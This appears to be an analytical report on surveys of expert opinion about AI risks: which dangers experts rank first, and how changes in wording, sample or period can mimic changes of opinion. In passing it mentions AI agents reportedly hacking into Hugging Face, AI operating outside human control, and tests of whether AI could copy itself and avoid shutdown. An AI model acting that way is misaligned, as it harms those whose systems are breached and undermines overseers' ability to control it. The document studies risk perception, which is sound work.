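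However, they put power concentration first on the closest thing to a ranking, when the organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing various dangers. Forty-three of the 59 (73%) wanted more effort on human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less effort.

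The question was about extra effort, so the answers don't show that respondents thought dictators more dangerous than misaligned AI. A danger that already gets most of the field's attention can be the worst one and still not need more people. One respondent said they had answered mainly by what seemed most neglected. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. If forecasts of human-level AI keep moving earlier, misalignment could move back up this list even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous it is.

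One critic objected that the organisers had pointed attendees to widely read memos that argued for exactly this priority. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The respondents also belong to a fairly close-knit part of the field, and AI researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms are unlikely to attend such a summit.

### National security and foreign policy specialists

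Security practitioners have the clearest favourite of any group. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. They ranked the top threats that advanced AI poses to US national security. These were the threats that most often made their top three:

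- adversarial misuse of AI: 72%
- automated disinformation and manipulation of narratives: 51%
- security vulnerabilities in AI systems: 39%
- people gradually ceding agency to AI systems: 39%

A lead of 21 percentage points is far larger than any in the Delphi study. But the respondents have spent their careers on hostile states and terrorists, and the question was about national security, so a biased hiring tool or the loss of office jobs would hardly have qualified as an answer.

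The same respondents were surprisingly worried about loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. Their answers varied widely, and the middle half ran from 15% to 75%. But only one in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or higher. Many of them must therefore think people could lose control of AI without a global catastrophe, which would help explain why they ranked adversaries first.

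Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, supported the survey. That support may have influenced the results, but it can hardly explain why adversaries ranked first.

The ranking may already be out of date, because the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili is quite sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. Such incidents might have raised the figure for people ceding agency, but that threat would have needed 33 more percentage points to match adversarial misuse.

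Foreign policy experts have different worries from security practitioners. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts who would have the most advanced AI by 2035 and who would govern it. Their top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. Security practitioners and foreign policy experts often advise the same governments, so a minister could hear quite different warnings from each group.

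### Has automated AI research already taken first place?

Automated AI research does not rank first in any survey from 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that experts don't consider it the top risk, because hardly any surveys included it as an option. The rest of the evidence is public statements.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research", and warned that AI might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

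*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 in a later copy. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Field adds that OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the statement. Field also writes that researchers at the top companies worry about automating their own job "above all others". A survey could establish whether they rank this risk first, but Field's evidence is the same 25 interviews, and only seven of those participants worked at frontier companies at the time.

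The signatories' comments show that people with different concerns can sign the same text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote about the need for coordination as automated research speeds up progress. Dawn Song, who works on testing AI agents' hacking skills, emphasised that these agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger objected to a race without any assurance that the technology would serve the public. In a survey, these three might well have chosen three different risks.

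Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion followed in September. It matters mostly because Hinton and Bengio, who had warned about extinction for years, wrote it with senior people from the companies that are trying to automate AI research. This group is still not a sample of researchers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes further warnings from company insiders that month.

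A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November is weaker evidence. According to The Next Web, its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is harmless could sign because they dislike hypocrisy, so we can infer little from the signatures about what anyone fears most.

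This evidence makes it likely that automated AI research is already a leading concern among researchers at frontier companies, and it might well rank first if a poll of them listed it. The same is plausible for AI safety leaders, but they had no chance to say so. There is no sign of it among security practitioners, foreign policy experts or AI researchers in general.

Even at the companies, which risk ranks first could depend on how the question is worded. Most of the people who fear automated AI research fear it because of what it would lead to, so some would choose loss of control or power concentration instead if those were on the list.

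### Researchers who doubt an explosion is near

Fear of automated AI research doesn't require confidence that it will cause an explosion. In Field's count, 16 of the 25 participants doubted at some point in the interview that improvements would feed on themselves. Since 20 called automated AI research one of the worst risks, at least 11 people must have done both:

20 + 16 − 25 = 11

This is consistent, because a danger can be among the most serious even if it is unlikely or distant. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

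Nearly everyone in the interviews accepted that AI can speed up AI research. They disagreed about whether the gains compound, and this depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to build the next, and that each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each new step takes 1.5 times as much research, because the easy ideas have gone, then every gap is three quarters as long as the last:

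12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

On paper, progress becomes infinitely fast within four years, though in practice it would accelerate only until it reached some physical limit. But if each step takes three times as much research as the last, the gaps between steps grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and there is no explosion even though every generation is still twice as fast as its predecessor.

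According to Field, the interviewed sceptics' most common reason for doubting that an explosion is near was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough that gradual improvement won't produce, for example in memory, creativity or research judgement. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. Companies can train a model to program because a computer can check whether the code runs, but there is no similar check for which research ideas will prove important in ten years, and even experienced scientists often guess wrong.

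Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. If half of a 12-month project is waiting for experiments to run, infinitely fast researchers would still need six months, unless they had more chips or could run fewer experiments. Five participants thought a lack of good data might set the limit.

One participant thought that AI already improves AI research a little every month, and that this will continue gradually, where people can watch it happen, rather than as a sudden event.

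Forecasting panels have also been more cautious than the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of experts who regularly make predictions about AI, most of which fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. These two figures may be unreliable, because a reader has argued that they misreport the experts' answers.

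The panel's record so far doesn't support the sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Newer models had outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts by the time the institute published them. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, appeared in November 2026. Together with the programming results, this suggests that the panel expected too little, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040.

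These misses are evidence against the view that AI would stay bad at research tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether AI progress will compound, since AI could become excellent at programming and mathematics while chips remain the bottleneck. Accelerating progress would be better evidence. According to Field, the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019, and some analysts find a doubling time of about four months since 2024. The shorter doubling time could result from AI speeding up its own development, but also from companies spending much more money.

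Productivity figures have a similar problem. Anthropic says its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but are probably not eight times as productive.

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the abilities of today's systems make recursive self-improvement plausible, but that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. If so, neither believers nor sceptics have good grounds for confidence.

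The forecasting panel expects faster AI progress to make some of the other risks worse, though slower progress would not eliminate them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. So a forecaster who doubts an intelligence explosion can still agree with the interviewees that acceleration makes other dangers worse.

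### The rankings side by side

Some groups appear twice because their answers differ from one measure to another.

| Group | Fieldwork | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists questioned by Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | How severe will the harm from each risk be by 2030? | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie at 3.49 out of 5 |
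| The same specialists | September–November 2025 | 272 | Which three risks concern you most? | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 3,718 written answers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Malicious use, 10.6% |
| The same researchers | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 | Which negative impacts could AI have? (ready-made list) | Disinformation |
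| Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 | Is automated AI research a significant risk, and why? | No ranking; 20 put it among the most severe and urgent risks |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Which risks should get more or less effort? | Power concentration; 73% wanted more effort |
| US national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 30 April–15 July 2026 | 111 | What are the top threats of advanced AI to national security? | Adversarial misuse, in the top three for 72% |
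| Foreign policy experts surveyed by CFR | Published in 2026 | 350 | Who will have and govern the most advanced AI by 2035? | No single leader; job disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture are among the top concerns |

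## Telling a change of opinion from a change of method

Three recent surveys asked different groups of experts different questions, so the differences between their results are no evidence that anyone changed their mind. In date order, the results seem to show experts' fears moving from fake news to weapons. Disinformation came first on O'Donovan and colleagues' ready-made list in mid-2024. The specialists questioned by Saeri and colleagues most often chose weapons and cyberattacks in late 2025, and American security practitioners put adversarial misuse far ahead in mid-2026.

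Before treating a difference between two surveys as a shift in opinion, a forecaster should check, in this order, that:

1. the same kinds of people answered
2. the questions had the same wording
3. respondents chose from the same list of risks
4. the answers covered the same period
5. the difference is larger than sampling error

Sampling error comes last because it is pointless to calculate it for different people or different questions.

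### The same people

Pollsters have reused the exact words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives results from two of these polls, in which 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Because the polls asked different groups, the lower figure doesn't show that support fell, though the dates and percentages alone would suggest it.

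It is harder to notice a change in the mix of people within a group that keeps its name. Suppose 60% of researchers at frontier companies and 10% of other experts would name automated AI research as their main worry. In a panel where 4% work at frontier companies, the total is 12%. If the organisers recruit better next time and the companies' share rises to 30%, the total is 25%:

0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 10% = 12%

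0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%

The figure has doubled although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing company researchers only with other company researchers avoids this problem, and questioning the same people again is better still.

### The same wording

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is unusually useful here, because its organisers gave different versions of some questions to random groups of respondents. Any large difference between the groups must come from the question. These are the 2023 results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

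| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of human-level AI | Name the year for a given probability: 17 years away | Give the probability for a given year: 34 years away |
| Machines that outperform people at everything | "Every task": 2047 | "All occupations": 2116 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | Caused by AI advances: median 5%, mean 16.2% | Caused by people's inability to control AI: median 10%, mean 19.4% |
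| The same outcome, with a time limit | At any time: median 5%, mean 16.2% | Within 100 years: median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Two years after human-level AI | Explosive technological progress: median 20% | AI vastly better than people: median 10% |
| More priority for safety research | Definition without AI bias as an example | Definition with it: no significant difference |

The 17-year gap in the first row is larger than the actual 13-year shift in the group's forecast between 2022 and 2023. If the organisers had used only one version in 2022 and only the other in 2023, they could have reported a large change that hadn't happened or missed the real one. They avoided this by using both versions every time and weighting them equally.

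Answers about extinction varied less, but still enough to mislead. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% did, depending on the version of the question. Answers within the same survey therefore differed by as much as 13 points. The fall between 2022 and 2023 that looked surprising was ten points, and it is evidence of a change of opinion only because the wording had stayed the same.

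The way a question is asked can have far larger effects. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey, replies that this effect has been seen only once, and that someone who means a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair point about the 5%, but nobody seems to have tried the experiment on AI researchers.

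### The same list of risks

Suppose 100 experts each name their main worry. Misuse ranks first with 30 votes, followed by loss of control with 26 and false information with 24. The other 20 experts choose something else. The next year, the survey replaces misuse with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 16 of the 30 who chose misuse pick the first and 14 the second. Loss of control now ranks first with the same 26 votes.

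This could easily happen to the leading concern in the Delphi study, because "weapons & cyberattacks" combines two risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The combined entry got 26.8%, compared with 23.5% for power concentration. If a new list separated weapons from cyberattacks, power concentration would rank first unless nearly everyone who chose the combined entry picked the same half, or used two of their three choices on both.

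The effect of merging two categories is harder to work out when people can choose several. The combined share for disinformation and the loss of a shared reality could be anywhere from 22.1%, if the same people chose both, to 43.7%, if nobody chose both. Even the individual answers wouldn't show exactly what a survey that offered the two as one option would have found, because anyone who chose both would have had a choice left for another risk.

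When respondents rate every risk separately, as in the Expert Survey, splitting a risk into several entries doesn't divide its votes. It may even help, since a subject with three entries has three chances to come first. A forecaster comparing two surveys with different lists should regroup both into the same broad families and check whether the top-ranked subject still comes first. If the result depends on the grouping, the surveys don't clearly show that one risk has displaced another.

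### The same period

A longer period should produce higher probabilities even if nobody is more worried. The Delphi participants gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the danger stayed the same from one five-year period to the next, the chance over ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.215)² ≈ 38%

In practice, people don't consistently adjust their answers to the length of the period they are asked about. In the Expert Survey, a limit of 100 years did not change the median answer for extinction. So there is no reliable formula for converting a five-year answer into a ten-year one.

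A question can also cover a different period when it is repeated in the same words. "Over the next five years" meant up to 2030 when Saeri and colleagues asked in 2025, and would mean up to 2032 in a 2027 repeat. An expert who has always expected AI-designed viruses to become dangerous in 2031 would leave them out in 2025 and choose them in 2027. Keeping 2030 as the end date would instead shorten the period from five years to three. The organisers of a repeat could give each version to a random half of the participants, which would show how much of any change in the answers comes from the period covered.

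### Sampling error

Sampling error is the part of a result that depends on which members of a group happened to answer. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks led power concentration by 3.3 percentage points. If 272 people answered and the two shares were independent, the standard error of that lead would be:

√[(0.268 × 0.732 + 0.235 × 0.765) / 272] ≈ 0.037

Researchers usually rule out chance only when a difference is at least about twice its standard error. This difference is smaller than its standard error of 3.7 points, so first place is close to a tie.

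The true standard error is probably a little larger. Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 participants saw the question and chose up to three risks, but the published percentages don't fit 272 answers. The figure for dangerous capabilities is 21.6%, while 58 people out of 272 would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. The top five percentages do fit 213 answers, as 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people. Because 214 people completed all three rounds, the figures may well come from the final round alone. With 213 answers, the standard error is 4.2 points.

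The shares aren't independent either, since each person could choose both risks. The more people chose both, the smaller the standard error of the lead. But the lead would pass the usual significance test only if nearly all of the 50 people who chose power concentration had also chosen weapons and cyberattacks, which is hard to believe.

If the published shares were exactly right for all AI risk specialists and another 213 of them answered the same question, power concentration would beat weapons and cyberattacks about one time in five by chance. Three other risks were within about five points of the lead, so the chance that a different risk would come first is higher. Distinguishing a lead of 3.3 points from chance would take roughly 1,300 respondents. Support for a single risk would have to differ by about eight points between two separate panels of 213 to show that it had changed.

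These calculations treat the participants as a random sample, but some volunteered through a public form and others joined after colleagues nominated them. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the calculated uncertainty.

### Criticisms of the Expert Survey

The Expert Survey passes most of these checks from one wave to the next, but critics doubt that its answers were ever representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections to the 2023 wave.

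Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some told respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist. That is a large assumption, but it can't explain the 5% median, because the direct questions about extinction don't include it and their medians were 5% or 10%. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

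Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, complained that respondents were asked about extinction without being told how it would happen. Grace, one of the organisers, concedes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, or how much of the probability was for literal extinction. The survey can show that researchers take very bad outcomes seriously, but it is a poor guide to which danger they expect to cause them.

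A third complaint is self-selection, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. AI Impacts makes several replies, some better than others.

Drop-out doesn't explain the 2023 median of 5%. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The median would still be 5% even if the missing people were always the least worried. Drop-out could still distort comparisons with 2022, when far more people gave up partway.

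The best evidence against the charge of self-selection comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They can't have joined to promote a cause, and their median estimate for the chance of extinction was also 5%. It is less clear how much more worried the others were. In one table of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%. Another table gives that median as 5%, so at least one table is wrong.

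The organisers also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who ignored the invitation, suspected that busy, senior people would be missing, and these figures partly support her. Most such characteristics made little difference to the answers. But the organisers couldn't tell from public information what the people who didn't reply think about AI risk.

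A tiny informal poll by the organisers suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks this unlikely. The effect, if it were true, is easy to estimate. Among respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose every objector would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. With a response rate of 15%, the share of everyone invited who would give at least 5% is:

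0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 0.90 × 57.8% ≈ 53%

That is still over half, so the median would hold. However, the poll consisted of 12 people who told the organisers in 2024 why they hadn't taken part, and two of them gave reasons of this kind. If the true rate is two in twelve, the share falls to 49.6% and the median to just below 5%. In either case, the typical researcher does not appear to think the danger negligible, but the exact median is less certain than AI Impacts implies.

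The organisers sent a vague invitation to every author they could find, which is a better way to recruit than circulating a link among friends. Mitchell's other objection, that the venues did not include FAccT or the other main conference on AI ethics, still holds. Adding those conferences might well raise the ranking of biased systems, so the organisers would need to report their authors' answers separately to keep the series comparable.

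The last criticism is about motives, because AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about existential risk. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find without pleasing anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias if the aim were to create it. This is a persuasive defense of the data's honesty, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people interested in extinction chose to ask so much about it. That complaint matters because the extinction result made the headlines.

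If worried people were always too likely to reply, each survey would overstate concern, but the trend could still be right. But this bias may have changed over time. The organisers offered everyone $50 in 2023, and the survey has become better known with each wave, so both supporters and critics can recognise the invitation more easily.

### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The Expert Survey's 5% is for extinction and O'Donovan and colleagues' 3.4%, from the following year, is for existential risk, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

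But the 5% is a probability, and the 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk as their main worry. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance of extinction, and three of them worried about it more than anything else, a survey of the group would find a median estimate of 5%, with 3% naming extinction as their main worry.

The real figures suggest that even pessimists often have another main worry. One in ten respondents to the Expert Survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. If O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents were similar, and everyone who named existential risk came from that most pessimistic tenth, about two thirds of the tenth named something else. If the 4.0% who named alignment and control also came from that tenth, about a quarter of it still named something else. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys recruited differently and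 only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited gave usable answers.

The two numbers can also move in opposite directions. A rise in AI-assisted fraud might push existential risk down the list of main worries in the same year that faster AI progress raises the median probability of extinction. A forecaster needs answers to the same question from different times to detect a change in either number.

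### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Forecasters often have no survey and must rely on insiders' accounts of what "everyone in the field" now thinks. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested how accurate such accounts are. The survey, run in May and June 2022, asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. Respondents then predicted how many of their peers would agree.

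| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
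| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

Respondents predicted other researchers' views almost perfectly on language understanding, a famous controversy, but were wrong by 30 points on scaling. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of recent large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error.

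The survey also has weaknesses. Its 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. About 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. On the one question about catastrophe, 36% of all respondents and 46% of women agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A later survey that reached more women could therefore show rising concern without any change of opinion. A change of wording could have the same effect, since some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison.

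A claim that a whole field has started to fear something may therefore be wrong by tens of percentage points, even if the person making it is sincere and well connected. This matters for automated AI research, where much of the evidence about company researchers comes from a few of them describing conversations at work. It would help to ask people both what they fear and what they think their colleagues fear. If only the second figure rises, people are talking about the risk more without fearing it more.

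## What makes experts change their minds

Forecasting the next change in expert opinion requires some idea of what caused the earlier ones. There are four main candidates: new evidence about what AI can do, arguments, social influence from prominent people and funders, and turnover, in which people with other views join a group or leave it. Each cause should change opinion at different times and affect different people's answers.

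| Explanation | When opinion should change | Whose answers should change |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after people learn of a new ability or an incident | People who hadn't expected it, whichever camp they belong to |
| Argument | After people read or discuss a case that is new to them | Newcomers to the subject |
| Social influence | After prominent people speak out or funders change priorities, even if there is no new evidence | People who know them, admire them or depend on their money |
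| Turnover | Gradually, as a group hires, grows or loses members | Nobody's, although the group's average changes |

The four can also work together. A demonstration might convince one well-known researcher, whose colleagues then follow without having looked at the evidence themselves.

### Four months of argument

The most ambitious test of whether argument changes experts' minds was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause,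 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI did make particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

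But the tournament may not have fairly tested whether argument changes experts' minds. Participants recalled written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where a reply could take more than a week. The dropout rate was 51% among the specialists and 19% among the superforecasters. The two groups also had different social ties. About 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

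Neither group could point to a better record, either. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on those questions.

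### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023 the same institute tried again, with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

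The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments don't fully explain that drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A frightening development can therefore make experts less pessimistic if they expect society to respond. A similar effect may explain why fewer respondents to the Expert Survey gave high answers in 2023 than in 2022, but nobody asked the respondents for their reasons.

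Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the camps closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species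 has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader replied that people who predict a break with the past have to use such arguments, since precedent is against them. Another answered that if an argument doesn't persuade smart people with a good forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough. That rule is reasonable when one side has clearly forecast better, but the tournament's near-term results don't clearly show that the superforecasters had.

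What the sceptics said would move them was a real-world demonstration of dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how far an informative event might move someone. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives the event a 20% chance. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The two possible answers must average to today's estimate, because someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried already. In this example, the event more than triples the sceptic's estimate but leaves it far below the 25% at which the worried group began. A forecaster should therefore expect the two groups to keep disagreeing even after striking evidence.

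### Newcomers at a Harvard talk

Argument works better on people who are new to the subject. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. A 35-minute conversation followed, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard about the subject:

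| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

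The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but most people's answers didn't change, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Even these averages are rough because the bands are so wide that a person who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved by 20 points.

The audience was also self-selected, and some people may have given higher answers afterwards because they felt they were expected to. There was no comparison group, the second survey came straight after the event, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to draw any conclusion from.

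The pattern across the rows is more convincing than the overall rise, because all the groups started from similar estimates. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an argument can change a group's average only while many members haven't yet heard it. Many machine-learning researchers may not have heard the argument about AI risk when *Superintelligence* came out, but few AI safety specialists can still be unfamiliar with it.

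### Asking the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best source on how individual experts' views change, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. In the first round, that summer, they predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

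The panel answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These are small rises for nine months of rapid progress, but some individual answers changed much more: about 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by as much.

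Turnover can't explain this rise, since these were the same people, but new evidence could. The superforecasters had expected less from AI than the experts had, so recent progress should have surprised them more, and they moved about twice as far as the experts did. They might also have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them, though. The scale measures impact, whether good or bad, so the rise doesn't show growing fear. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

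The evidence was arriving faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

A wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 gives some idea of how much evidence about speed ought to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put that chance at 2% by 2100, and if progress is rapid, at 10%. Suppose new results persuade an expert to raise the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, and that slow progress is the only alternative:

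0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

The expert's estimate nearly doubles, even though they haven't changed their view of what each kind of progress would lead to. The risk they rank first might also stay the same, because faster progress could make several dangers worse at once.

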